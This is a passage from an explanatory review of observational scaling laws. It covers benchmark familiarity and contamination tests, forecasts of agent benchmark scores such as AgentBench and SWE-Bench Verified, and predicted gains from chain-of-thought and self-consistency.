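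This result alone could have another explanation, since so much fine-tuning might hide real differences. The team therefore tried to create the gap artificially by fine-tuning older models on the task data and comparing them with the same models without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models had a lead similar to that of the newer models, and it disappeared when both groups received further fine-tuning.

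Another experiment helps separate task practice from contamination. On ARC-C and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear lead under the standard scoring, which compares how likely a model finds each possible answer. They did lead when given the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Memorised answers would probably have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem to have become better at multiple-choice questions in general.

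For observational scaling laws, this matters when a new task doesn't reward the same practice. Take the published formula for Persian questions, which gives MMLU a weight of 2.08 and GSM8K a weight of 2.89. If a newer model's extra 0.07 and 0.19 on those tests are all due to practice that doesn't carry over to Persian, they raise P by

2.08 × 0.07 + 2.89 × 0.19 = 0.69.

This doubles both the predicted odds of a right answer and the Llama-2-equivalent compute, but the ability to answer Persian questions doesn't change. If the practice does carry over, the higher prediction is correct, but a forecaster usually doesn't know whether it does.

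### Does the result hold for reasoning models?

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the same idea to models trained to reason about mathematics. They first showed that one model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, varied by more than 16 percentage points depending on which of four datasets they used to fine-tune it.

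The alternative method needs only one problem with a known answer, which the model trains on first to learn the format. The model then trains on the benchmark's questions without the answers, and receives a reward whenever its answer matches the majority of its attempts. Accuracy was nearly as high on questions held out of this training, so the method doesn't seem to work by overfitting to particular questions.

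In the developers' published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by 27 points on average. After Wang and Heckel gave the base model and the fine-tuned versions the same additional training, the average lead almost vanished. Much of the apparent improvement in reasoning was probably an improvement in showing, in the expected form, what the base model could already do. The method can't distinguish understanding from memory, though, because training with majority voting could also bring out any answers the base model had memorised during pretraining.

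DeepSeek-R1-Distill was an exception and kept its lead. Its developers trained it on the output of a much stronger model, which suggests that learning from a stronger model can add something that practice alone doesn't. Phi also learned from text that other models wrote, so its results are harder to dismiss as familiarity with tests. But nobody in these studies gave Phi and its rivals equal practice and then compared their equivalent compute.

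### Testing for contamination

If a benchmark has a known publication date, contamination should mostly help models released after it. Zhang and colleagues used this to test AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems from a mathematics competition held in February 2025. Their comparison test was MATH-500, which all the models postdate. They fitted

log-odds(AIME 2025) = α + β × log-odds(MATH-500) + γ × (1 if released after AIME 2025, otherwise 0).

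If both scores follow logistic curves in compute, their log-odds should be linearly related. A positive γ means that later models do better on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 scores would predict. Across 90 models, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence of inflated scores, but they conclude that modest contamination remains possible. A two-sided p-value of 0.15 means that the estimate is about 1.44 standard errors from zero, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 standard errors below zero to 3.4 above it, which is more than twice the estimate. The true shift would have to be about twice the estimate for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

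The test also measures only an average shift. If only a few of the later models had seen the problems, the others would dilute the effect, and one memorised problem raises a model's score by only 3.3 points. If both benchmarks were contaminated, the effects could cancel out. A significant result would have been ambiguous too, because reasoning training that helps more with hard competition problems than with MATH-500 would also make γ positive. The finding is some evidence against widespread, severe contamination of AIME 2025, but we can infer little from it about any particular model or any other benchmark.

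### What happens when researchers control the data?

In an experiment, researchers can change one training choice and hold the rest fixed, which lets them answer questions they can't answer by comparing public models. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs on the Line* with more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of models saved during training. They trained some of the models themselves and took others from public collections.

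They asked how a model's loss on general text relates to its loss on benchmark questions, which measures how badly it predicts the correct answer. The relationship closely followed a curve of the form

benchmark loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂,

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses achievable with that training data, and K and κ set the shape. If a change in the recipe moves models along this curve, they get better or worse at both things together. If it moves them to a new curve, the same text loss now comes with a different level of ability.

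Changing the pretraining data clearly changed the curve, and even removing duplicate documents from one dataset moved it slightly. Changing the tokenizer usually made only a small difference. One group of public models was an exception, possibly because of another difference in how they were built. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, also made only a small difference, and changing the model size or optimiser settings had almost no effect.

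Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on this finding to compare architectures with little compute. They argue that pretraining loss is enough to show which model will be more capable if the data stay fixed. They checked this on several easy benchmarks with two transformer variants that differ in where they place normalisation layers, and all the models followed a common trend from loss to accuracy. They warn that changing the data breaks this relationship, so their method doesn't work for choosing between datasets.

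Architecture can still affect a family's efficiency. A better architecture can reach the same loss with less compute, which raises the family's capability scores for a given budget. The training data also change which abilities come with a given loss. This fits the observational evidence well, since Phi and the code models have unusual profiles across benchmarks that a saving in compute alone would not produce.

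Lourie and colleagues also found a less visible source of differences, the tuning of settings such as the learning rate. For models with 4 to 34 million parameters, they saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each scale, but they got an accurate one with 256. Larger models were much less sensitive to tuning. If a developer tunes a family's smallest models poorly, those models will fall below the family's true line, and the line through all its members will look too steep. This probably matters mainly for very small models, such as Pythia's 70-million-parameter version.

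### Why coefficients from public models are not causal effects

In a fit to public models, the coefficient on compute describes how scores differ between models trained with different amounts of compute. It equals the effect of adding compute only if the models are otherwise comparable. They usually aren't, because newer models tend to be trained with more compute, better data and more practice on test-like tasks.

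When a fit leaves out something that affects scores, the error in a straight-line fit is

estimated gain from compute = true gain + (effect of the omitted factor × its change per tenfold increase in compute).

Suppose the share of newer models in a sample rises by 30 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. Newer models had a 19-point lead on GSM8K, so a fit that ignores release date would overstate the gain from compute by about 0.3 × 19 = 5.7 points per tenfold increase. Adding release date to the fit reduces this error, but the estimated effect of date then includes every other change in training recipes over the same period.

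Developers' decisions about what to publish can push the error in the opposite direction. Imagine that a developer trains four models, where more compute adds 0.20 to the score and better data also adds 0.20:

| | Ordinary data | Better data |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Large model | 0.60 | 0.80 |

If the developer doesn't publish the model that scored 0.40, the public small models average 0.60 and the large ones 0.70. Compute then appears to add 0.10, half the true value, because small models needed better data to be worth publishing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both problems, selection and changes over time, in their sample. Since the two errors can have opposite signs, we can't be sure whether a typical coefficient is too high or too low.

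Giving each family its own intercept accounts for differences shared by all its members, but training recipes also vary within families. Falcon's 7B, 40B and 180B models were trained on 1.5, 1.0 and 3.5 trillion tokens, respectively. CodeLlama-70B had about twice as much additional training data as the smaller CodeLlama models. Between Phi-1.5 and Phi-2, actual compute rose 19-fold, while Llama-2-equivalent compute on multiplication rose only fivefold. This could mean that Phi's recipe benefits less from scale or that the recipe changed between the two models, but two data points aren't enough to tell which.

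A coefficient that mixes the effects of compute, data and test practice can still forecast scores well, as long as future models combine all three in the same way as past ones. But it is unreliable for predicting which change to a training recipe would help.

### What would identify a cause?

The most reliable way to test the effect of a training choice is to train models that differ only in that choice. For Phi, this would mean training the same architecture on synthetic text and on ordinary web text, with the same number of tokens and equal tuning. Researchers would need to train models of several sizes, because a benefit at 1 billion parameters may shrink or grow at 70 billion. They would also need to repeat the runs at each size to measure random variation.

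Researchers comparing a model trained on synthetic text with one trained on web text would also have to decide what counts as equal compute. Matching only the training compute would show how useful the synthetic text is once it exists. To find out whether generating that text was a better use of compute than more training on web text, they would have to give the web-text model extra training compute equal to the compute used for generation.

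Finally, the tests should include questions written after the training data were collected, in formats unlike those in either dataset, and the researchers should compare the models again after giving both the same additional training on each task. If the model trained on synthetic text led on familiar benchmarks but lost its lead after the additional training, familiarity would be the likely cause of that lead. If it kept its lead after that training and also did better on the new questions, that would be good evidence that synthetic text makes a model more capable for the same training compute.

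## Can scores on ordinary benchmarks predict how well a model works as an agent?

Scores on ordinary benchmarks predicted, at least roughly, how well 2023 models worked as agents. The evidence comes mostly from one strong model, GPT-4. Forecasting later agents is harder because their scores also depend on the software around the model and on how long the model is allowed to work.

### What does an agent benchmark measure?

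An MMLU question needs a single answer, while an agent benchmark gives the model a goal and has it act over many turns in an environment such as a computer terminal or a shopping site. The model receives the result of each action before producing the next one.

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) brings together eight such environments and tests 27 models on them. Three involve code or data: a Linux terminal, a database and a knowledge graph (a large network of linked facts). Three are games: a card game, lateral thinking puzzles and household chores described in text. The other two are web shopping and web browsing. A web shopping task takes about 5 turns and a household task about 35.

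Small weaknesses matter more over many turns. Suppose any single mistake ruins a 35-turn task. A model that gets each turn right 98% of the time would finish 49% of its tasks, while a model at 95% would finish 17%. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so the true difference is probably smaller.

Agents also fail in ways that a multiple-choice test can't show. In the household tasks, 64% of runs ended because the model chose an action that the environment didn't allow. In the database tasks, 53% ended because its output had the wrong format. In the puzzles, 83% of runs hit the turn limit or got stuck in repetition. So in 2023 it was unclear whether scores on exam-like questions would predict how well a model works as an agent.

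The overall AgentBench score is a weighted average. Each environment's score is divided by the average of all the tested models on it, and the eight results are averaged:

overall score = (1/8) × sum of (model's score / average model's score).

An average model therefore scores about 1. GPT-4 scored 4.01, Claude-2 scored 2.49, and the best open model, CodeLlama-34B, scored 0.96. The weights make each percentage point count for more in hard environments. The average was 3.5% on the puzzles and 30.7% on web shopping, so an extra percentage point on the puzzles adds almost nine times as much to the overall score as one on web shopping.

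### The 2024 test

Ruan and colleagues asked whether capability scores could predict the overall AgentBench score and the average success rate on AgentBoard, a similar collection. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AgentBoard* dataset covers nine environments, and a model succeeds only if it completes the whole task. Both collections include the household and web shopping environments.

The researchers used post-trained models, such as Llama-2-Chat, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and Claude. They collected the models' scores on MMLU, ARC-C, HellaSwag, Winogrande, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, then fitted the curve as they had for arithmetic.

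OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the training compute of their models, so *Observational Scaling Laws* couldn't use its usual compute cutoff to choose which models to hold out. It held out the top 10% of models on each agent benchmark instead. These were GPT-4 and Claude-2 on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard.

### GPT-4's predicted score

The published formula for AgentBench lets us work out the prediction for GPT-4. The calculation assumes a GSM8K score of 0.92.

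| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4 score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.34 | 0.864 | 2.02 |
| ARC-C | 0.82 | 0.963 | 0.79 |
| HellaSwag | 0.32 | 0.953 | 0.30 |
| Winogrande | 0.54 | 0.875 | 0.47 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.60 | 0.590 | 0.35 |
| GSM8K | −0.42 | 0.920 | −0.39 |
| HumanEval | 2.63 | 0.872 | 2.29 |
| Constant | | | −6.37 |
| P | | | −0.52 |

With h = 0.99, the predicted score is 0.01 + 0.99 × σ(−0.52) = 0.38. Assuming a GSM8K score of 0.80 instead would change the prediction by only about 1 percentage point.

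To compare this prediction with GPT-4's observed score of 4.01, we need to put both on the same scale. Ruan and colleagues scaled the agent scores to lie between 0 and 1 but don't say how. With AgentBench's weights, a model that scored 100% in every environment would get about 10.1, so dividing by 10 is the natural choice. That makes GPT-4's observed score 0.40, within about 0.02 of the prediction.

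Dividing by 10 also works at the other end of the range. The formula predicts about 0.035 for Llama-2 7B Chat, and its observed score of 0.34 divided by 10 is 0.034. A very different scaling would not have fit at both ends.

The formula can also express GPT-4's result as Llama-2-equivalent compute, this time using the chat models as the reference:

P = log₁₀ C − 5.52, with C in units of 10^21 FLOPs.

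To match GPT-4 as an agent (P = −0.52), a Llama-2 chat model would need C = 10^5 units of compute, or 10^26 FLOPs, which is about 120 times the compute of Llama-2 70B. P rises by only 1 for each tenfold increase in compute, compared with 2.22 for multiplication and 5.50 for subtraction. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% on AgentBench would take about 25,000 times as much Llama-2 compute. Progress on AgentBench looks gradual on this measure, but these estimates extend the line far beyond the largest Llama-2 model.

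### How much does one good prediction prove?

GPT-4 is the only model in the AgentBench test that requires real extrapolation. Claude-2 scored 2.49, barely above the 2.44 of Claude 1.3, which was used in the fit. On AgentBench, only GPT-4 is more than 10 percentage points ahead of the other models, although Ruan and colleagues describe the held-out models in general that way. The test on a second benchmark, AgentBoard, adds no other model that requires real extrapolation.

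The fit also had to determine the formula's five numbers from only about 20 models, because just 22 of the 27 AgentBench models appear in the researchers' table of benchmark scores. Two or three components gave the best predictions. But as with arithmetic, the number of components was judged on the same models being predicted, which makes the test a little too easy.

The formula also couldn't be compared with a curve based on compute, because the compute of the closed models is unknown. We therefore can't tell how much the three components improve on something simpler, such as the average of the seven benchmark scores. GPT-4 led on nearly all of those benchmarks, so almost any sensible method would have ranked it first. Predicting the size of its lead was harder, and the formula did that well.

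In another check, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to the weakest 80% of models on AgentBench and used it to predict the rest. This time the curve somewhat underestimated the stronger models, although they still followed the general trend. If the four best of the 22 models are left out, the highest remaining score is Claude Instant's 1.60, and the others are all below 1. When the scores are converted to a scale from 0 to 1, nearly all the remaining data lie under 0.10, too close to zero to determine the curve's shape.

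This second check is closer to the situation of someone who has just written a hard agent benchmark. Most available models will fail nearly all of its tasks, and its creator will want to know when a stronger model will start to succeed. The forecast may well be too low for such a benchmark.

GPT-4's overall AgentBench score is uncertain by more than the 2-point prediction error, so a prediction that close is partly luck. *ChatGLM* (2024), a report on a family of Chinese language models, repeats the AgentBench comparison without the card game, which took too long to run. This lowers GPT-4's overall score from 4.01 to 3.69, although its results on the other seven environments are unchanged. The household environment has only 50 test tasks, so GPT-4's 78% success rate on it has a standard error of about 6 points.

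### Is programming what makes a good agent?

HumanEval has the largest weight in both formulas. It accounts for about three fifths of the difference in P between GPT-4 and Llama-2 70B Chat on AgentBench. Ruan and colleagues conclude that programming ability matters for agents. This is plausible because agents often act by writing commands, and a programming test also rewards output in an exact format.

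The other weights agree much less:

| Benchmark | Weight for AgentBench | Weight for AgentBoard |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 2.63 | 3.36 |
| MMLU | 2.34 | −0.10 |
| GSM8K | −0.42 | 2.28 |

MMLU and GSM8K scores probably rise together so closely that a small sample can't separate their effects, so the weights are unlikely to measure what agents need. If they did, general knowledge would be vital on one agent benchmark and useless on the other, and the reverse would be true of mathematics.

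Even the weight on HumanEval doesn't mean that more training on code will produce a better agent. CodeLlama-13B and Llama-2 13B share a starting point, and the AgentBench formula predicts about 0.05 for the post-trained version of each, because CodeLlama's higher programming score offsets its lower knowledge. CodeLlama actually scored 0.056 and Llama-2 scored 0.077. CodeLlama did much better at web shopping (43.8 to 25.3) but got 0 in the card game, where Llama-2 got 26.4. Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest that training on code helps with tasks that follow a fixed procedure and may hurt more general thinking.

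Capability scores did not predict that Llama-2 70B Chat would do no better as an agent than the 13B version (0.78 to 0.77). The result held after the runs were checked and repeated. On the rescaled measure, the formula predicts about 0.08 for the larger model, which is right, and 0.05 for the smaller one, which is too low. The larger model is clearly ahead on all the ordinary benchmarks except HellaSwag, Winogrande and similar ones, but this made no difference to how the two performed as agents.

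### Predicting an agent before its model exists

Sloth doesn't need a finished model's benchmark scores, so it could in principle predict how well a planned model would work as an agent. Maia Polo and colleagues tried it on AgentBench, but they had to drop the family intercept to avoid overfitting.

This is a serious concession, because the intercept gave Sloth most of its advantage on ordinary benchmarks. The obstacle is a lack of data, since agent benchmarks are slow and expensive to run and few families have several members with published agent scores.

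Pimpale and colleagues avoid families altogether. They forecast the frontier, meaning the best performance of any known model at a given time, and compare six routes to it:

| Starting point | Directly | Through PC-1 | Through Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | date → benchmark | date → PC-1 → benchmark | date → Elo → benchmark |
| Training compute | compute → benchmark | compute → PC-1 → benchmark | compute → Elo → benchmark |

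Elo ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. If one model's rating is d points higher, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In the ratings that Ruan and colleagues collected in February 2024, a version of GPT-4 had 1,162 points and Llama-2 70B Chat had 1,082. With an 80-point lead, GPT-4 should beat Llama-2 70B Chat 61% of the time.

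Pimpale and colleagues use only frontier models for the step from date to capability, meaning models that were better than everything released before them. Developers keep releasing small, cheap models, so a line through all releases would describe the average release rather than the best one.

### Why take a detour through Elo?

The two steps of the Elo route can be written as

Elo = a + b × date

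log-odds of success = c × Elo + d.

Putting the first equation into the second gives

log-odds of success = (b × c) × date + constant.

The result is a logistic curve in release date, which one could also fit directly. Fitting it in two steps helps because the two slopes can be estimated from different data. Many models have an Elo rating, which gives a long record for estimating b. Far fewer have agent scores, but all of those can help to estimate c, including scores from models that were never at the frontier.

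The forecast multiplies two slopes, Elo points gained per year and log-odds of success gained per Elo point, so an error in either one affects it. Suppose the best model succeeds 20% of the time on a hypothetical benchmark, the frontier is expected to gain 100 Elo points a year, and each 100 points multiply the odds of success by 4. The odds would go from 1:4 to 1:1, so the forecast for next year is 50%. If the frontier actually gains 150 points, the odds rise eightfold to 2:1, and the actual success rate is 67%.

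### How accurate was the back-test?

Pimpale and colleagues tested their routes on 38 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, by fitting earlier data and predicting later results. They first compared how well each measure predicts benchmark scores, which lie between 0 and 1:

| Predictor | Error |
|---|---|
| PC-1 | 0.068 |
| Elo | 0.080 |
| Training compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

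A model's scores on other tests predict its agent score better than its training compute does, and much better than its release date does. This ranking supports the main idea behind observational scaling laws.

Forecasting a future model's score also requires predicting its PC-1 or Elo. The best of the six methods that make both predictions had an error of 0.082. That would usually be accurate enough to distinguish a benchmark that models will half solve from one they will nearly solve.

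PC-1 had the lowest error, but Pimpale and colleagues used Elo for their agent forecasts because the best models were nearing the maximum scores on the benchmarks behind PC-1. Elo has no maximum score, and Chatbot Arena also rates closed models, which the Open LLM Leaderboard doesn't cover. The comparison probably overstates PC-1's advantage, because PC-1 summarises benchmarks from the same leaderboard as the scores it is used to predict, while Elo comes from people's votes on conversations.

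A larger problem is that the back-test used only the leaderboard's ordinary tests, not agent tasks. Its error of 8 points is evidence that the frontier moves steadily, but it can't serve as a margin of error for an agent benchmark, where results depend on much more than the model.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts in February 2025 for three agent benchmarks. SWE-Bench Verified has 500 real software problems, which an agent solves by changing the code so that hidden tests pass. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions. RE-Bench has machine learning research problems, scored so that the agent's starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1.

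For the first two, the paper gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. Elicitation is the effort put into prompts, tools and agent software to get the best performance from a model.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |

The forecast for RE-Bench was 0.73, so the best agents would make up nearly three quarters of the distance to the expert's solution.

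On SWE-Bench Verified, the difference between low and high elicitation is 33 points, or 165 problems, which is four times the error of the best route in the back-test. Better elicitation multiplies the odds of success by 5.7 on SWE-Bench Verified and by 1.6 on Cybench. The gap on Cybench is only four or five tasks out of 40, which could be due to chance.

Because the forecasts are so far apart, a result can look better or worse than predicted depending on which one it is compared with. A hypothetical agent that solved 75% of SWE-Bench Verified in January 2026 would have beaten the 54% forecast for simple, general agents by 21 points, but fallen 12 points short of the 87% forecast for agents tuned to the benchmark for months. A fair check therefore has to match the agent software as well as the date, and it should use the same number of attempts per task.

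### What elicitation does to a prediction

An observational scaling law for agents predicts performance with the agent software that the fitted models used. In AgentBench, models think briefly before each action and get one attempt, without search or repeated sampling. A curve fitted to AgentBench results forecasts how a stronger model would do in the same set-up. It does not estimate the best performance that anyone could get from the model.

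The SAgE team at Princeton University, which runs a public comparison of agents called the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, first ran Claude Opus 4.5 with the team's standard agent on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research from its code. The model did far better with agent software based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the team declared the benchmark solved. Some of the gain came from correcting grading errors by hand.

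The model's ordinary benchmark scores were the same in both runs, so no formula based on them could have predicted the difference. Better software could change the curve's slope as well as its height, because developers often build agent software around their own models, and stronger models may make better use of complicated tools. If every model gained equally, an analyst could account for the better software by shifting the curve upwards.

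Running models with different agent software can also distort a fit without anyone noticing. Developers have good reason to publish results from their best software, and researchers who test older or weaker models may use simpler software. If the stronger models in a sample have better software, the fitted curve will be too steep because it will include the effect of the software as well as that of capability. The safest remedy is to run all the models with the same software, as AgentBench did.

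### What about reasoning models?

Pimpale and colleagues warn that their forecasts may be too low because the forecasts don't account for recent progress in inference scaling, which means letting a model use more compute while it answers. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, were the main new example when the paper came out.

Such models can make the forecast wrong at either step. They might make Elo rise faster than before, in which case the forecaster would soon see the new trend. They could also be better agents than other models with the same Elo, since people who vote on short conversations may not notice an ability to plan fifty steps ahead. In the invented example, doubling the odds of success at the same Elo would raise next year's result from 50% to 67%, so the forecast would be 17 points too low even though the Elo trend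 looked normal.

### Agent scores also depend on time

More recent work often predicts agent scores from the time or compute that an agent uses on a task. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, follows five models on 134 tasks for up to 12 hours. Average performance closely follows the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β),

where t is the time so far, S_max is the level the curve approaches, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of that level, and β sets the steepness. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of time, so it has the same shape as an observational scaling law with time in place of capability. The fits have R² values of at least 0.997.

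The published values show why one number per model may not be enough:

| Model | S_max | β | t_mid | Fitted score at 1 hour | Fitted score at 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.8 hours | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.9 hours | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 4.8 hours | 0.21 | 0.38 |

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 are almost level after one hour, and Opus is ahead after twelve. GLM 5.1 has the highest fitted limit, S_max, but the lowest score at both times. That limit is an extrapolation far beyond the 12-hour experiment, and a smooth fit over those 12 hours is weak evidence for it. A forecaster who uses capability scores to predict these models' agent scores has to specify how long the agents may work.

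Smooth averages can also hide what happens on single tasks. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* looks at individual tasks in two agent evaluations and finds that new models start solving tasks in ways that are hard to predict from older models. However, 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, although the full evaluation allows 50 million per run. It seems easier to predict that a new model will be better than to predict which tasks it will be the first to solve.

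### Robots that learn from their attempts

In *Where is Physical RSI capability from?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) extend the method to robotics. They study what they call physical recursive self-improvement, in which a language model controls a two-armed robot and uses the result of each attempt to revise its own code, tools and notes before trying again, while its weights stay fixed. Six systems each had up to 17 rounds of revision on 18 tasks, such as stacking blocks, inserting a key and pouring a liquid.

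The researchers sorted 17 public benchmarks into four groups: spatial reasoning, perception, coding, and agent software use. They tested whether the benchmark scores predict how the systems rank, but not the exact scores behind that ranking. A plain average of the four groups correctly ranked the systems by the best score each reached. For each pair of systems, a formula fitted to the other four systems also correctly predicted which of the pair would reach half of its total improvement first.

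The chance of putting six systems in exactly the right order by luck is 1 in 720. But part of the order is easy to guess. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 1, 7 and 12 tasks, and their version numbers give the same order. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and note that they have no independent systems to check it on.

Coding scores had the weakest link with every measure of success, which seems to contradict the heavy weight on HumanEval in 2024. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-6 Astra on two public coding tests but solved only 1 task, while Astra solved 15. One likely reason is that differences in an ability stop predicting success once every model has it. HumanEval scores ranged from 0 to about 0.9 among the models of 2023, but all six of these systems program well enough to write their own control software. Moving a robot arm also requires spatial reasoning that working in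 a terminal doesn't.

Spatial reasoning was most closely linked to performance on the first attempt, and perception to the score eventually reached, each with a rank correlation of 0.94. For six systems,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / 210.

A value of 0.94 means two neighbours in the order have swapped places. If one system drops two places and the two below it each move up one, the value falls to 0.83. Li and colleagues suggest that different abilities limit different stages of improvement, but with so few systems, a single model could change which ability appears to matter most.

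A different kind of forecast gave more detailed results. It fitted Astra's improvement curve over 17 rounds to the first five rounds of GPT-6.1 Sol, and predicted the remaining twelve with an average error of 0.019. Assuming no further improvement gave an error of 0.112. Both models come from OpenAI, and a solved task keeps its full score in all later rounds, which makes the curves smoother. Still, using the agent's first five rounds made it possible to predict its later scores, whereas the public benchmarks predicted only a ranking.

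## Can the gains from chain-of-thought and self-consistency be predicted?

The gains from chain-of-thought and self-consistency were roughly predictable for the base models of 2024 on school mathematics. Ruan and colleagues used weaker models to predict how accurately stronger ones would answer with and without each technique, and took the difference as the gain. These forecasts are less useful for current models because developers now train models to reason before they answer. Little published work predicts the gain from such training across model families.

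### How the two techniques work

Chain-of-thought prompting makes a model write out its reasoning before the answer. The prompt includes a few worked solutions, and the model imitates their style. Suppose someone buys three packs of 12 pens and gives away 7, and the model has to work out how many are left. A model that answers directly has to produce 29 without any intermediate steps. With chain-of-thought, it first writes 3 × 12 = 36, and can then use that result to calculate 36 − 7 = 29.

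Self-consistency extends chain-of-thought by having the model write several separate chains of reasoning for the same question, with some randomness in its choice of words, and taking the most common final answer. If the wrong chains all give the same answer, a vote among five chains raises accuracy from 60% to 68%, but lowers it from 40% to 32%. Wrong answers to arithmetic questions usually differ from one another, so a vote can help even when fewer than half of the chains are right. But it can do little for a model that almost never or almost always finds the right answer.

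### Fitting one curve with the technique and one without

Some researchers had argued that chain-of-thought helps only large models, so that small models can't show how much it will help. Ruan and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, the set of mathematical word problems. They ran their base models in three ways:

- with example questions and answers but no reasoning
- with eight examples that included reasoning
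- with the same reasoning examples and a vote among five chains, sampled at a temperature of 0.7 (a setting that controls randomness)

The researchers removed GSM8K from the benchmarks behind the capability scores, since using GSM8K results to predict themselves would be trivial. They then fitted a separate observational scaling law to each set of results, using only models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B.

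All three curves predicted the stronger models' performance well, and more reliably than curves based on training compute or number of parameters. They still outperformed the compute curves when the team varied the share of models in the test set from 60% to 5%.

A gain is harder to predict than either of the two accuracies it compares, because errors in both curves affect it. If each curve is typically off by 5 percentage points and the errors are unrelated, the predicted gain is typically off by √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points. If both curves are too high for the same model, the errors partly cancel.

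### How large is the predicted gain?

The published formulas, with C as Llama-2-equivalent compute in units of 10^21 FLOPs, are:

direct answer: P = 1.09 × log₁₀ C − 4.77

chain-of-thought: P = 2.04 × log₁₀ C − 5.53

chain-of-thought with self-consistency: P = 2.19 × log₁₀ C − 5.74

Putting each P into the logistic function gives the predicted accuracies. The first two rows of the table correspond to Llama-2 7B and 70B.

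| C (10^21 FLOPs) | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | With self-consistency | Gain from chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 6% | 17% | 18% | 10 points |
| 840 | 17% | 61% | 66% | 44 points |
| 8,400 | 38% | 92% | 95% | 54 points |
| 84,000 | 65% | 99% | 99% | 34 points |

The gain rises and then falls because the two S-shaped curves climb at different points. Both accuracies start low, then accuracy with reasoning climbs quickly while direct accuracy is still near the bottom of its curve. Once accuracy with reasoning is close to 100%, it can barely improve, and direct accuracy catches up.

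The gap between the two curves is widest at 4.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, where it is about 56 points and the curves are equally steep. A logistic curve's steepness is the slope of P times accuracy times (1 − accuracy), which at this compute is 2.04 × 0.87 × 0.13 = 0.23 with reasoning and 1.09 × 0.31 × 0.69 = 0.23 without it.

The formula predicts an eventual decline because it assumes that direct accuracy also approaches 100%. If some problems need more steps than a model can ever do without writing them down, direct accuracy will level off below 100% and part of the gain will remain. Results from the weaker models can't show whether this happens, since even Llama-2 7B has a direct accuracy of only 6% on the curve.

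The curves cross at 6.3 × 10^21 FLOPs, where both accuracies are 2%. Below that point, the formulas predict that chain-of-thought lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point. So chain-of-thought can seem useless in small models and powerful in large ones, even though both curves are smooth.

Whether the gain from chain-of-thought grows with compute also depends on how it is measured. Chain-of-thought multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.9 at Llama-2 7B's compute, by 7.5 at Llama-2 70B's, and by 19 at ten times Llama-2 70B's. This odds ratio keeps growing even after the gain in percentage points starts to shrink.

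The gain can also be expressed as extra training compute. Without reasoning, a Llama-2 model would need about 10 times the compute of Llama-2 7B to match what the 7B model achieves when it uses reasoning. The equivalent figure for Llama-2 70B is about 70 times, but this is only a rough indication because it relies on extending the line far beyond any Llama-2 model.

Self-consistency adds much less, with a largest predicted gain over chain-of-thought of about 5 points. For Llama-2 70B, the gain is equivalent to that from about 30% more training compute, while five chains take roughly five times as much computation per question as one. The comparison may slightly understate the benefit of voting, because the formula for chain-of-thought alone uses greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the likeliest next token. A single randomly sampled chain would probably do a little worse.

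### Which benchmarks predict the gain?

The weights on the standard benchmarks change once the models reason:

| Benchmark | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, chain-of-thought | BIG-Bench Hard, direct | BIG-Bench Hard, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.53 | 5.03 | 1.41 | 0.84 |
| HumanEval | 1.92 | 2.58 | 3.63 | 5.62 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.16 | 1.75 | 0.11 | −0.44 |
| HellaSwag | 1.22 | −0.10 | 0.75 | 1.57 |
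| XWinograd | 0.13 | −2.39 | 0.61 | 1.96 |

Ruan and colleagues conclude from the GSM8K weights that models with more general knowledge (MMLU) and better programming ability (HumanEval) gain more from chain-of-thought, while better common sense doesn't necessarily help. The evidence for MMLU is strong on GSM8K, where MMLU accounts for nearly two thirds of the difference in P between Llama-2 7B and 70B with chain-of-thought, compared with about a third without it.

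The conclusion doesn't carry over well to BIG-Bench Hard, where the weight on MMLU falls when models reason. The weight on HumanEval rises on both tests, but on GSM8K it rises less than the weight on TruthfulQA, which has no obvious connection to arithmetic. As with agents, the weights probably don't show what reasoning requires, because they depend too much on which benchmark scores happen to move together.

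### Do some families gain earlier?

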